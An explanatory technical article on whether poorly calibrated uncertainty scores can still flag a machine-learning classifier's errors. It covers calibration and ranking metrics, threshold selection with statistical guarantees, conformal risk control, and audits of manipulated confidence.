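# Whether poorly calibrated uncertainty estimates can still tell a machine-learning system when it is likely to be wrong

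## Uncertainty scores, calibration and ranking

An uncertainty score is a number that a machine-learning system attaches to a single output, such as a label for an image. It should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. A confidence score is an uncertainty score with the sign reversed. Systems use these scores to decide whether to rely on an output. For example, a program that reads medical scans can hand a doubtful scan to a radiologist, and an automated car can brake when its camera software has low confidence about the road ahead. Using a system's own scores this way is called self-assessment. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) describes self-assessment as an output, separate from the prediction, that measures the system's confidence in that prediction.

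Researchers often judge uncertainty scores by their calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a classifier makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Many neural networks are poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, an old five-layer design, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

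The ResNet's scores may still help catch its mistakes, even though they are poorly calibrated. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, by Sicking, Akila and colleagues at Fraunhofer and Volkswagen (2022), discusses downstream tasks, in which another part of the system uses the score to make a decision. It argues that for these tasks the score "often remains useful even when some desirable distributional properties are not met", including calibration, as long as it correlates strongly enough with the actual error. The paper gives three examples. A detector of out-of-distribution inputs (inputs that differ in kind from the training data) can let an automated car stop safely when it meets one. A perception system can recognise false detections, such as the reflection of a pedestrian in a window, so that the car ignores them when it plans its motion. In a factory, high uncertainty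 in an automated inspection can send the workpiece to a person for a second look.

The claim is somewhat intuitive, because in each example the system compares the score with a threshold to pick one of two actions. Doubling both the threshold and every uncertainty score would not change where the car stops.

Calibration can matter, however, to someone who reads the score as a probability. Canal and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player can keep $20, or give it back and open a box that may hold $100. An AI system predicts that the money is there, with confidence *c*. They count a full box as a net profit of $80, so the player should open it when 80*c* exceeds 20, or when *c* is above 25%. (After a win she would hold $100, which moves the break-even point to 20%, but the examples below work with either threshold.) A confidence of 90% where the true frequency is 60% does no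 harm, since she should open the box either way. But if the confidence is 30% and the true frequency is 10%, she opens the box when she should keep the $20, which costs her money on average. So even this player needs good calibration only near the threshold.

### Three separate requirements

Sicking and colleagues sort what a user might require of an uncertainty estimate into ten categories, three of which concern the quality of the scores. They list global calibration, local calibration and the ability to solve downstream tasks as separate requirements.

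Global calibration compares the distribution of the scores with the distribution of the errors over a whole dataset. It allows large mismatches on single inputs, and even a constant score can achieve it. Local calibration requires a match at every input, so if the score implies a 5% chance of error for an input, the true chance of error for that input must be 5%. Very few datasets include true uncertainties, so local calibration can rarely be checked directly. Sicking and colleagues suggest measuring calibration on subsets instead, such as safety-critical traffic scenes, because uncertainties that are too high elsewhere in the dataset can mask ones that are too low on those scenes.

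They hold that local calibration implies the other two requirements. It implies global calibration because a score that is right at every input is also right on average. The claim about downstream tasks needs a qualification. A locally calibrated score ranks inputs by their true chance of error, which is the condition that Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) set for an optimal confidence score in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. No other score computed from the same input can rank them better, but even the best ranking may be poor at identifying errors. For example, if noise in the data gives every input the same 20% chance of error, the only locally calibrated score is a constant, which can't distinguish errors from correct predictions.

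Sicking and colleagues do not specify which type of correlation to use or what minimum value counts as "sufficiently strong". In their framework, the engineer turns each quantitative requirement into an acceptance criterion, which consists of a description of the relevant inputs, a measure of quality and a value that the measure has to reach. The required value depends on the application. A gambler can make money with a win rate of 50.1%, while a safety-critical system that works in 99.9% of situations may still need a fallback for the rest.

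### Where the scores come from

The most common score for a classifier costs nothing extra. The last layer of the network produces one raw number $z_k$, a logit, for each of the $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

The largest $p_k$ serves as the confidence. The formula does not ensure that these numbers match observed frequencies, even though they look like probabilities. The entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, is a related uncertainty score that is low when one class has nearly all the weight and high when many classes share it.

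Other scores are based on disagreement among several predictions for the same input. In an ensemble, engineers train several networks on the same task and average their softmax outputs. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network by running the input through it several times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and using the variance of the results as the uncertainty score. Both methods multiply the computing time, but only the ensemble needs extra storage.

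A network that predicts a quantity, such as a distance, can have a second output for the variance of its own error. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, give the usual training objective, which assumes that the true value $y$ has a Gaussian distribution around the prediction $f(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Training minimises the average of

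$$\frac{(y-f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\log\sigma(x).$$

The first term is large when the error is large and the predicted variance is small. Raising the variance everywhere would shrink that term, so the logarithm penalizes larger variances. A predicted variance mostly captures noise in the data, while ensembles and dropout are better suited to estimating uncertainty from a lack of training data.

An uncertainty score, whatever its source, has no true value to check it against. Tambon and colleagues describe two other ways to evaluate it, each with its own measures. One is to check whether the score works as a proxy for error, high on wrong outputs and low on correct ones, and the other is to check its calibration.

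### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration for a classifier with predicted class $\hat Y$, true class $Y$ and confidence $\hat P$ as

$$P(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite dataset can verify this for every value of $p$, so the standard measure, the expected calibration error or ECE, works with groups. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width and places each of the $n$ predictions in the bin $B_m$ that contains its confidence. Within each bin it takes the share of correct predictions, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. The ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

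$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is the best value. The result depends on where the bin edges fall, and according to *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021), a poor choice of bins can bias the estimate or make it unstable.

When a network predicts a quantity, calibration concerns the size of the error. Engineers divide each error by the uncertainty the network predicted for it and look at how these ratios are spread over the dataset. Tambon and colleagues note that there is less agreement on definitions in this setting.

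### Measuring ranking

A ranking is the order in which a score places outputs, from the least to the most likely to be wrong, whatever the score's values. One measure of its quality is the error AUROC (the letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). Draw one wrong and one correct output at random, and let $U_{\text{wrong}}$ and $U_{\text{correct}}$ be their uncertainty scores. Then

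$$\text{error AUROC}=P(U_{\text{wrong}}>U_{\text{correct}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(U_{\text{wrong}}=U_{\text{correct}}).$$

The second term counts a tie as half a success, as in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which states the same formula in terms of confidence. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure needs no threshold. It depends only on the order of the scores, so any correction that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.

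A system that withholds some of its outputs also has to care about how many it withholds. Let $e_i$ be 1 if output $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is correct, let $u_i$ be its uncertainty score, and let the system accept every output with a score of at most $t$. The coverage $\phi(t)$ is the share of outputs that it accepts, and the selective risk $r(t)$ is the error rate among them:

$$\phi(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[u_i\le t],\qquad r(t)=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[u_i\le t]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[u_i\le t]}$$

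$\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Moving $t$ from strict to lenient and plotting $r$ against $\phi$ gives the risk-coverage curve. Geifman and colleagues plotted this curve for a CIFAR-100 classifier with softmax confidence. The error rate fell from about 0.29 when the classifier answered every input to about 0.06 when it answered only the half of the inputs it was most confident about.

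The area under this curve, the AURC, sums it up in one number, and lower is better. If $r_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ outputs with the lowest uncertainty, then

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k.$$

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, call the AURC the leading measure for classifiers that can withhold answers. The AURC depends on both the ranking and the classifier's accuracy, whereas the error AUROC, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out, ignores accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 example, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.048, because a classifier with 29% errors has to accept some of them once its coverage passes 71%. To compare classifiers, Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract this unavoidable part and report the excess.

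When errors come in sizes, as they do for a predicted distance, a rank correlation takes the place of the error AUROC. Spearman's version ranks the outputs once by uncertainty and once by the size of the actual error. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of output $i$, and there are no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For example, four predictions might have stated uncertainties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres and actual errors of 10, 20, 40 and 30 metres. Only the last two are out of order, so $\sum_i d_i^2$ is 2, where $d_i$ is the difference between prediction $i$'s rank by uncertainty and its rank by error. This gives a $\rho$ of 0.8, even though every error is at least seven times the stated uncertainty. Even correct predicted variances rarely give a $\rho$ of 1, because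 each individual error is partly random.

### Ten predictions under two scores

A confidence score can be poorly calibrated and still rank correct predictions above wrong ones. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and eight are correct. Score A gives all ten the same confidence, so it is calibrated if that confidence is 80%, but it can't separate the correct predictions from the wrong ones. Score B gives all ten high confidence, with slightly more for the correct ones, so it ranks them perfectly even if it is overconfident.

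| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the eight correct predictions | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Confidence of the two wrong predictions | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| ECE (10 bins) | 0 | 0.182 |
| Error AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.2 | 0.031 |

Under score A all the predictions share one bin, with an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.80, so the ECE is 0. Under score B they also share one bin, the one from 0.9 to 1. The average confidence there is (8 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.982 against an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.182. (With 20 bins, an edge at 0.95 separates the wrong predictions from the correct ones and the ECE becomes 0.198, a small case of the trouble with bins.)

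The error AUROC compares each of the 2 wrong predictions with each of the 8 correct ones, which gives 16 pairs. Score A ties in all 16, so its AUROC is 0.5. Score B gives the wrong prediction lower confidence in all 16, so its AUROC is 1. A confidence threshold of 0.97 on score B removes both errors and keeps all eight correct predictions, for a coverage of 0.8. No threshold on score A can separate the errors from the correct predictions, because each one accepts either everything or nothing.

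The AURC formula assumes that the outputs have distinct scores, but score A has ties. Its AURC of 0.2 is the average result of breaking those ties at random. According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), one published implementation treated tied outputs as separate decisions, which adds noise to the curve, and another let the risk fall to zero below the lowest coverage that the score could reach. The second error would make score A look better than it is, because its lowest non-zero coverage is 100%.

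A score can therefore be calibrated but unable to rank, like score A, or rank perfectly despite poor calibration, like score B. Similar examples appear in the literature. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a constant confidence of 0.6 for a model that is right 60% of the time. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) compares a model that returns the same base rate for everyone with one that returns slightly below 0.5 for every negative case and slightly above 0.5 for every positive one. The second model separates the cases perfectly, but its scores are poor estimates of the actual risk.

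Petersen and colleagues call calibration and ranking ability "fully orthogonal", which is slightly too strong. If a score is perfectly calibrated and takes more than one value, outputs with higher confidence are correct more often, so the score must rank better than chance. But the improvement over chance may be very small, and a low ECE on a finite dataset doesn't guarantee any improvement.

Measured scores can come close to both extremes. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports on probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal signals to predict whether a particular rare failure will occur. Their ECE was below 0.02, but their AUROC for that failure ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 across the models, little or no better than chance for some. A probe can get a low ECE on a rare failure by always predicting a low probability. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite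 pattern in open-source language models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families. Their confidence separated correct from incorrect answers well, but their ECE was high.

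## An image classifier that withholds its least certain answers

An image classifier can withhold its answer when its confidence is below a threshold and pass the image to a person. If the confidence is calibrated, an engineer can calculate the threshold from how harmful an error is compared with a withheld answer. The engineer can also fit the threshold on validation data (labelled images not used in training), which only requires that correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

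### Calculating the threshold from the costs

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and a withheld answer costs $d$, the price of having a person look at the image. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, giving it costs $1-p$ on average. Withholding is cheaper when

$$1-p>d,\quad\text{or}\quad p<1-d.$$

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. With $d=0.2$, the classifier should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

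An overconfident classifier that follows this rule answers too often. Suppose its confidence is 0.85 on a group of images where only 65% of its answers are correct. With $d=0.2$, it answers all of them at an average cost of 0.35, although having a person check them would cost only 0.2 per image. As in the game with the box, an inaccurate confidence does no harm if it is on the same side of the threshold as the true probability of being correct. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) make this point about Chow's rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*.

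Still, the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible to obtain in practice. The paper also reports that earlier studies on real datasets got better results from thresholds fitted to the ROC curve, which depends only on how the score ranks the data.

### Fitting the threshold on validation data

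To fit a threshold, the engineer tries different values on the validation images, counts the errors and withheld answers for each, and picks the value with the lowest weighted total. If the classifier is overconfident, the fitted threshold is higher to compensate.

The engineer can also do this without knowing the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car's autopilot, where it is hard to assign a meaningful cost to handing control back to the driver. She can set a maximum error rate for the accepted answers and look for the highest coverage (the share of images that the classifier answers), or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest error rate.

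Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both of these goals lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's costs. The best rule accepts an answer if its probability of error is below some cut-off and withholds it if the probability is above. The cut-off equals $d$ under Chow's rule, but with a maximum error rate of 2% it can be well above 2%, because the limit applies to the average over accepted answers, most of which have a lower probability of error.

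### When a single threshold is the best rule

A fitted threshold works well only if a higher uncertainty score really does mean a higher chance of error. To get the exact condition, let $q(u)$ be the probability of error among outputs with uncertainty score $u$. Consider any rule that sees only the score, and let $a(u)$ be 1 if the rule accepts outputs with score $u$ and 0 if it withholds them. Its average cost is

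$$E\bigl[a(U)\,q(U)+(1-a(U))\,d\bigr]=d+E\bigl[a(U)\,(q(U)-d)\bigr].$$

The cost is lowest when the rule accepts every score with $q(u)<d$ and rejects every score with $q(u)>d$. If $q$ never falls as $u$ rises, the scores with $q(u)<d$ are those below a single threshold, so accepting only the scores below it gives the lowest cost of any rule based on the score.

Now suppose $q$ does fall somewhere, so that outputs with score $u_1$ are wrong more often than outputs with a higher score $u_2$. For any $d$ between $q(u_2)$ and $q(u_1)$, the best rule withholds at $u_1$ and accepts at $u_2$, which no single threshold can do. For example, suppose the outputs split evenly into low, medium and high uncertainty, with error rates of 10%, 1% and 30%. If withholding an output incurs a loss of 0.05, the best rule accepts only the medium-uncertainty outputs and has an average loss of 0.037, while the best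 single threshold withholds everything and has a loss of 0.05.

The same condition applies when the engineer sets a maximum error rate. If a rule withholds some outputs and accepts others that are more likely to be wrong, she can swap equal numbers of them to lower the error rate without changing the coverage. So the best rule accepts outputs in order, starting with those least likely to be wrong, until the error rate reaches the limit. If many outputs share the score at the cut-off, the rule may have to accept a random selection of them.

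Calibration is a special case of this condition. If the uncertainty score is a stated probability of error, perfect calibration means that $q(u)=u$, which rises with $u$. Any other function that never falls would work equally well. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020) note in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* that the largest softmax value works very well for deciding which answers to withhold, even though it is uncalibrated.

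However, the best rule based on a score can still be bad, because even a constant score meets the condition. Franc and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, that a "proper uncertainty score" must rank images by their true chance of error. A threshold on such a score is as good as any rule based on the image itself.

### Why six errors in 600 do not prove an error rate below 2%

Suppose the engineer has 1,000 validation images and wants an error rate of at most 2%. At some threshold the classifier accepts 600 of them and gets 6 wrong, an observed error rate of 1%. The true rate could be higher, since she may have been lucky with these 600 images. To allow for luck, she can calculate the error rate $b$ at which six or fewer errors would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

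$$\sum_{j=0}^{6}\binom{600}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{600-j}=0.05$$

The solution, about 1.96%, is the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound. If she had picked the threshold before looking at the labels, she could claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%.

She can't make that claim if she tried many thresholds on the same images and kept the one that looked best. Each threshold has up to a 5% chance that its bound is too low, and her search favours thresholds that did well by luck. With ten independent tests, the chance that at least one bound is too low could reach 40%. The real figure is lower because the thresholds share most of their images, but can still be well above 5%. *CascadeFilter* (2026) gives the same reason that separate bounds for each candidate aren't enough when the results decide which candidate to use.

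The simplest correction is to divide the 5% equally among the thresholds. With ten thresholds, each gets 0.5%, and the upper bound for 6 errors in 600 rises to about 2.6%. The bound would stay below 2% only if the classifier made at most three errors on the 600 images.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv built this correction into an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk, or SGR. The engineer supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled images, a maximum error rate $r^*$ and an acceptable probability of failure $\delta$. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

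1. Sort the images by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the confidence of the middle image, so that the classifier answers about half of them.
3. Count the accepted images and the errors among them, and calculate the upper bound with $\delta/k$ in place of 0.05, where $k$ is $\log_2 m$ rounded up.
4. If the bound is below $r^*$, move the threshold halfway towards accepting everything that is still in question. Otherwise, move it halfway towards the stricter end.
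5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has tried $k$ thresholds, and return the last one with its bound.

Because each step halves the range, the search tests only ten thresholds for 1,000 images. If the engineer tested all 1,000 possible thresholds and divided the allowed failure probability by 1,000, the bound on the error rate for 6 errors in 600 would be about 3.7%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and another 25,000 to check it. An answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. With a maximum error rate of 2% and a $\delta$ of 0.1%, a ResNet-50 network answered 59% of the test images, and 1.9% of those answers were wrong. The older VGG-16 network answered 54%, with an error rate of 1.8%. When only the first guess counted, ResNet-50 answered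 26% of the images under the same 2% limit.

The confidence score was the largest softmax value. This value is not an estimate of the chance that the true class is among the five best guesses, but SGR only uses it to sort the images. In all 38 combinations of dataset, network and error limit that the paper reports, the error rate on the test images was below the bound.

A poor ranking lowers the coverage but doesn't invalidate the bound at a given threshold. When VGG-16 answered 60% of the ImageNet images with one guess each, its error rate was 10% if the images were chosen by softmax confidence and more than 20% if they were chosen by Monte Carlo dropout. To meet the same error limit, a system using dropout would have to withhold many more answers. With a very poor ranking, SGR may not find any threshold that meets the limit, so the engineer has to check the bound it returns.

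SGR is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

### Searching without losing the guarantee

The proof of SGR has a gap because it treats each threshold as if it were chosen without using the labels. In fact, the errors at the first threshold determine whether the second is stricter or more lenient. Depending on the labels, the search could visit any of the $m$ thresholds, not just a fixed set of $k$.

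Dividing by $k$ is still safe if the engineer fixes the list of thresholds beforehand and the true error rate never falls as the threshold becomes more lenient. Suppose the search passes a threshold that is too lenient. Before this first mistake, it must have failed every too-lenient threshold it tested. It must also have passed every acceptable one it tested, because after failing one it would have tried only stricter thresholds, which are all acceptable. Only one sequence of at most $k$ thresholds fits this description, so $\delta/k$ for each is enough. The condition on the error rate holds if $q$ never falls.

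Other methods don't need this assumption. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) proves that the bounds hold for thresholds taken from the data if the engineer divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. *ShiftGuard* (2026) fixes all its candidate thresholds before using any labels and calculates bounds that hold for all of them at once with a probability of at least 95%. It can then pick the eligible rule that accepts the most images without invalidating the bounds.

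Dividing by the number of candidates can make the bounds looser than necessary, though, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases and their errors rise and fall together. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) recommends simulating these shared fluctuations, which can give much tighter bounds.

The engineer can also avoid the division altogether. *CascadeFilter* describes a scan that starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step, testing each threshold at the same level and stopping at the first failure. In a single scan, that level can be the full $\delta$. The scan can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$, however long the list is. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a popular method called Learn then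 Test also chooses thresholds this way.

In the example with 1,000 images, the threshold that accepts 600 images with 6 errors would pass, because its 95% bound on the error rate is 1.96%, as long as all the stricter thresholds had passed too. But the strictest thresholds accept very few images, and even with no errors, the bound falls below 2% only with at least 149 accepted images. The scan should therefore start at a threshold that accepts at least 149. If the error rate rises and then falls as the threshold loosens, the scan may also stop early and miss good thresholds further on.

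### Conformal thresholds

Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee. It limits the average error over all the validation sets the engineer might have drawn, so a particular validation set can still lead to a threshold with too many errors. SGR and Learn then Test limit the probability of that.

The original version of conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The error rate among accepted answers can rise, because a stricter threshold can remove a correct answer and leave the errors in. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that the ordinary method bounds only an expected loss over all inputs, including those the system doesn't answer.

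Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to classifiers that withhold answers. If $\alpha$ is the maximum error rate, he assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer and $\alpha$ to a withheld answer. These are the costs in Chow's rule with $d=\alpha$. The average loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

$$P(\text{wrong and accepted})\le\alpha\,P(\text{accepted}),$$

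which means that the error rate among accepted answers is at most $\alpha$. The algorithm picks the most lenient threshold whose average loss on the validation data is no higher than $\alpha$.

The amount by which this threshold can miss the target depends on its stability, meaning how much the loss changes when the engineer leaves out one validation image. With a good ranking, the error rate crosses $\alpha$ decisively as the threshold loosens, so removing one image barely moves the threshold. If every output has the same probability of error $\alpha$, the observed rate fluctuates around $\alpha$, and removing one image can move the threshold a long way. The method therefore needs a good ranking for a tight guarantee as well as for high coverage.

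Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-152 network, 1,000 validation images and a target accuracy of 90%. By resampling the validation data, he estimated that the instability could add 0.006 to the average loss. Accuracy was just under 90% without an allowance for this and slightly above 90% with one. Learn then Test was much more conservative, as expected from its stronger guarantee. He did not prove that such estimates of the instability are reliable, and left that for future work.

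Several recent methods control more than the error rate. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which images to accept and another to decide how many possible labels to return for each. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* provides a simultaneous guarantee on the system's error rate, coverage and net benefit. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses stability to choose thresholds for language models.

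All of these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same population as the validation data, and they can fail if the inputs change.

### Detecting dishonest refusals

A limit on the error rate doesn't make the individual confidence values accurate. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) give the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction that she won't develop it is probably correct, but her doctor might treat her very differently if he knew her risk was 30%. They trained a second network to withhold predictions whose confidence is likely to be miscalibrated. This reduced the calibration error among the accepted predictions by 18–25% compared with standard ways of choosing what to withhold.

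Calibration can also help expose a provider that withholds answers dishonestly. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that wants to keep certain people from getting loans without openly rejecting them. The lender could lower its model's confidence for this group, so that the model withholds its answer and the applicants face a long review. The model's predictions would remain as accurate as before, so an accuracy audit would not reveal the manipulation.

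A check of the ranking could also miss the manipulation. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues used census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, and lowered the model's confidence for married people in professional jobs. The model was right about 76% of this group and 85% of people overall, so somewhat lower average confidence for the group was reasonable. But the manipulation aimed for a confidence of about 55%, far below the group's accuracy. A ranking can't reveal this because it doesn't show how much lower the group's confidence should be.

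Their audit compares confidence with accuracy directly. The auditor supplies labelled examples that include people from any group that might be affected, and the provider runs its model on them. The audit then sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, as for the ECE, and raises an alarm if the gap between average confidence and accuracy in any bin exceeds a published tolerance.

The provider may want to keep its model secret, or may be tempted to report false confidence values. The audit addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The provider first commits to a model. It then proves that the confidence values came from this model and that the gaps are within the tolerance, and the auditor learns nothing else about the model.

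In another experiment, the researchers lowered an image classifier's confidence on pictures of willow trees, which made up 1% of the data. Its accuracy stayed at 84%, but confidence and accuracy differed by 0.58 in the bin they targeted. The overall expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.07 to 0.18. Changing 1% of the predictions can't move the ECE by more than 0.02, so most of this rise must have come from other images. The gap in the targeted bin is therefore better evidence of the manipulation.

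Other cases are harder to detect. In the census experiment the gap in the targeted bin was only 0.09, probably because the bin also contained people whose confidence was genuinely low. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.1 would have missed it. The audit also becomes less reliable when the auditor's data includes few people from the affected group, and it can be slow. The proof took less than a second per person on the census data but 333 seconds per image for a ResNet-50 that estimates age from photographs of faces, or almost four days for 1,000 photographs.

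Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further. Failure doesn't prove bad intent, since many models from honest providers are poorly calibrated. An honest provider that uses its scores only for ranking could also fail, unless it recalibrates the scores first.

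## What recalibration does to the detection of errors

An engineer can recalibrate an overconfident classifier by fitting a correction after training so that its confidence matches its observed accuracy. This often greatly lowers the expected calibration error (ECE), but Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that it usually improves error detection only slightly. A threshold can catch more errors at the same coverage only if the correction changes how the outputs are ranked by confidence, and the most common corrections barely change that ranking.

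### Corrections that keep the order

Suppose recalibration replaces every confidence $s$ with $\varphi(s)$, where $\varphi$ is strictly increasing. Then $\varphi(s_1)>\varphi(s_2)$ exactly when $s_1>s_2$. A threshold of $\varphi(t)$ on the new scores accepts the same outputs as a threshold of $t$ on the old ones, so the risk-coverage curve and the error AUROC stay the same.

In the example with ten predictions, score B gave 0.99 to the correct predictions and 0.95 to the wrong ones. A correction that raises 0.99 to 1 and lowers 0.95 to 0 keeps the order and reduces the ECE from 0.182 to 0. This helps someone who reads the score as a probability, but a threshold between 0.95 and 0.99 could already remove both errors. No such correction can help score A detect errors, because it gave every prediction 0.80 and equal scores stay equal.

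### Corrections that create ties

Histogram binning sorts the validation outputs into bins by confidence and replaces every score in a bin with the accuracy observed there. With ten bins, all of score B's predictions fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1, where the accuracy is 80%, so they all get a confidence of 0.80, which makes score B identical to score A. Binning reduces the ECE to 0 but also lowers the error AUROC from 1 to 0.5.

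Isotonic regression fits the never-decreasing function that best matches the validation labels. This function consists of flat steps, so it also creates ties. Rabanser and Papernot count both methods as order-preserving and argue that such corrections do not change the ranking. This is true only when there are no ties. Later in the paper, they advise against binning because the choice among tied outputs is effectively random.

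Binning can also reverse the order of two bins, which sometimes helps. In the earlier example with error rates of 10%, 1% and 30% at low, medium and high uncertainty, no single threshold on the original uncertainty could pick out the medium group. Binning would give the groups confidences of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.70, and a threshold of 0.95 would then accept only the medium group. The engineer needs enough validation data to be sure that the reversal isn't due to chance.

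### The gap to a perfect ranking

To measure how much a better ranking could achieve, Rabanser and Papernot compare each classifier with an oracle that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy on all inputs is $a$, the oracle's accuracy at coverage $c$ is

$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a\\ a/c & \text{if } c>a.\end{cases}$$

If the classifier's overall accuracy is 80%, the oracle makes no errors until it has to accept more than 80% of the inputs. At 90% coverage, the oracle's accuracy is 89%. The selective-classification gap $\Delta(c)$ is the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's actual accuracy among accepted answers. The average gap over all coverages equals the excess AURC.

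Not even the best score can always match the oracle, because correctness may be partly random given the input. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's answer to input $x$ is correct. Let $A_c$ be the set of inputs that the system accepts at coverage $c$, and let $A_c^*$ be the best possible set of the same size, made up of the inputs with the highest $\eta$. The ranking term is the average probability of being correct in the best set minus that in the actual set:

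$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)=E[\eta(X)\mid X\in A_c^*]-E[\eta(X)\mid X\in A_c].$$

The gap is then the sum of two parts:

$$\Delta(c)=\Bigl(\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(c)-E[\eta(X)\mid X\in A_c^*]\Bigr)+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c).$$

For example, suppose a classifier is right on 95% of easy images and 65% of hard ones, and half the images are easy. At a coverage of one half, the best set contains only easy images, so its accuracy is 95%. If the score instead accepts four easy images for every hard one, accuracy is 89%, and the total gap from perfect accuracy is 0.11. A better score could remove 0.06 of that gap, which is the ranking term. The other 0.05 would remain unless the classifier improved or the images became easier to tell apart.

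Rabanser and Papernot also give an upper bound for the gap. Besides the ranking term, it includes label noise, the limits of the model, chance variation in the test set, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data. The terms do not show how much each cause contributes, because label noise and the model's shortfall from the best possible classifier, measured on the accepted inputs, already add up to the error rate among accepted answers, which is at least as large as the gap. The printed formula for the model's limits also contains a mistake. For an input with a 10% chance of belonging to class 1, it gives a penalty of 0.8 to class 0, the better answer, and no penalty to class 1.

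The average gap depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If a score puts the answers in random order, the accuracy is $a$ at every coverage, and the average gap is $-a\ln a$, which is at most 0.37. This gap is 0.31 for a classifier with 60% accuracy but only 0.05 for one with 95%, although the score is useless in both cases.

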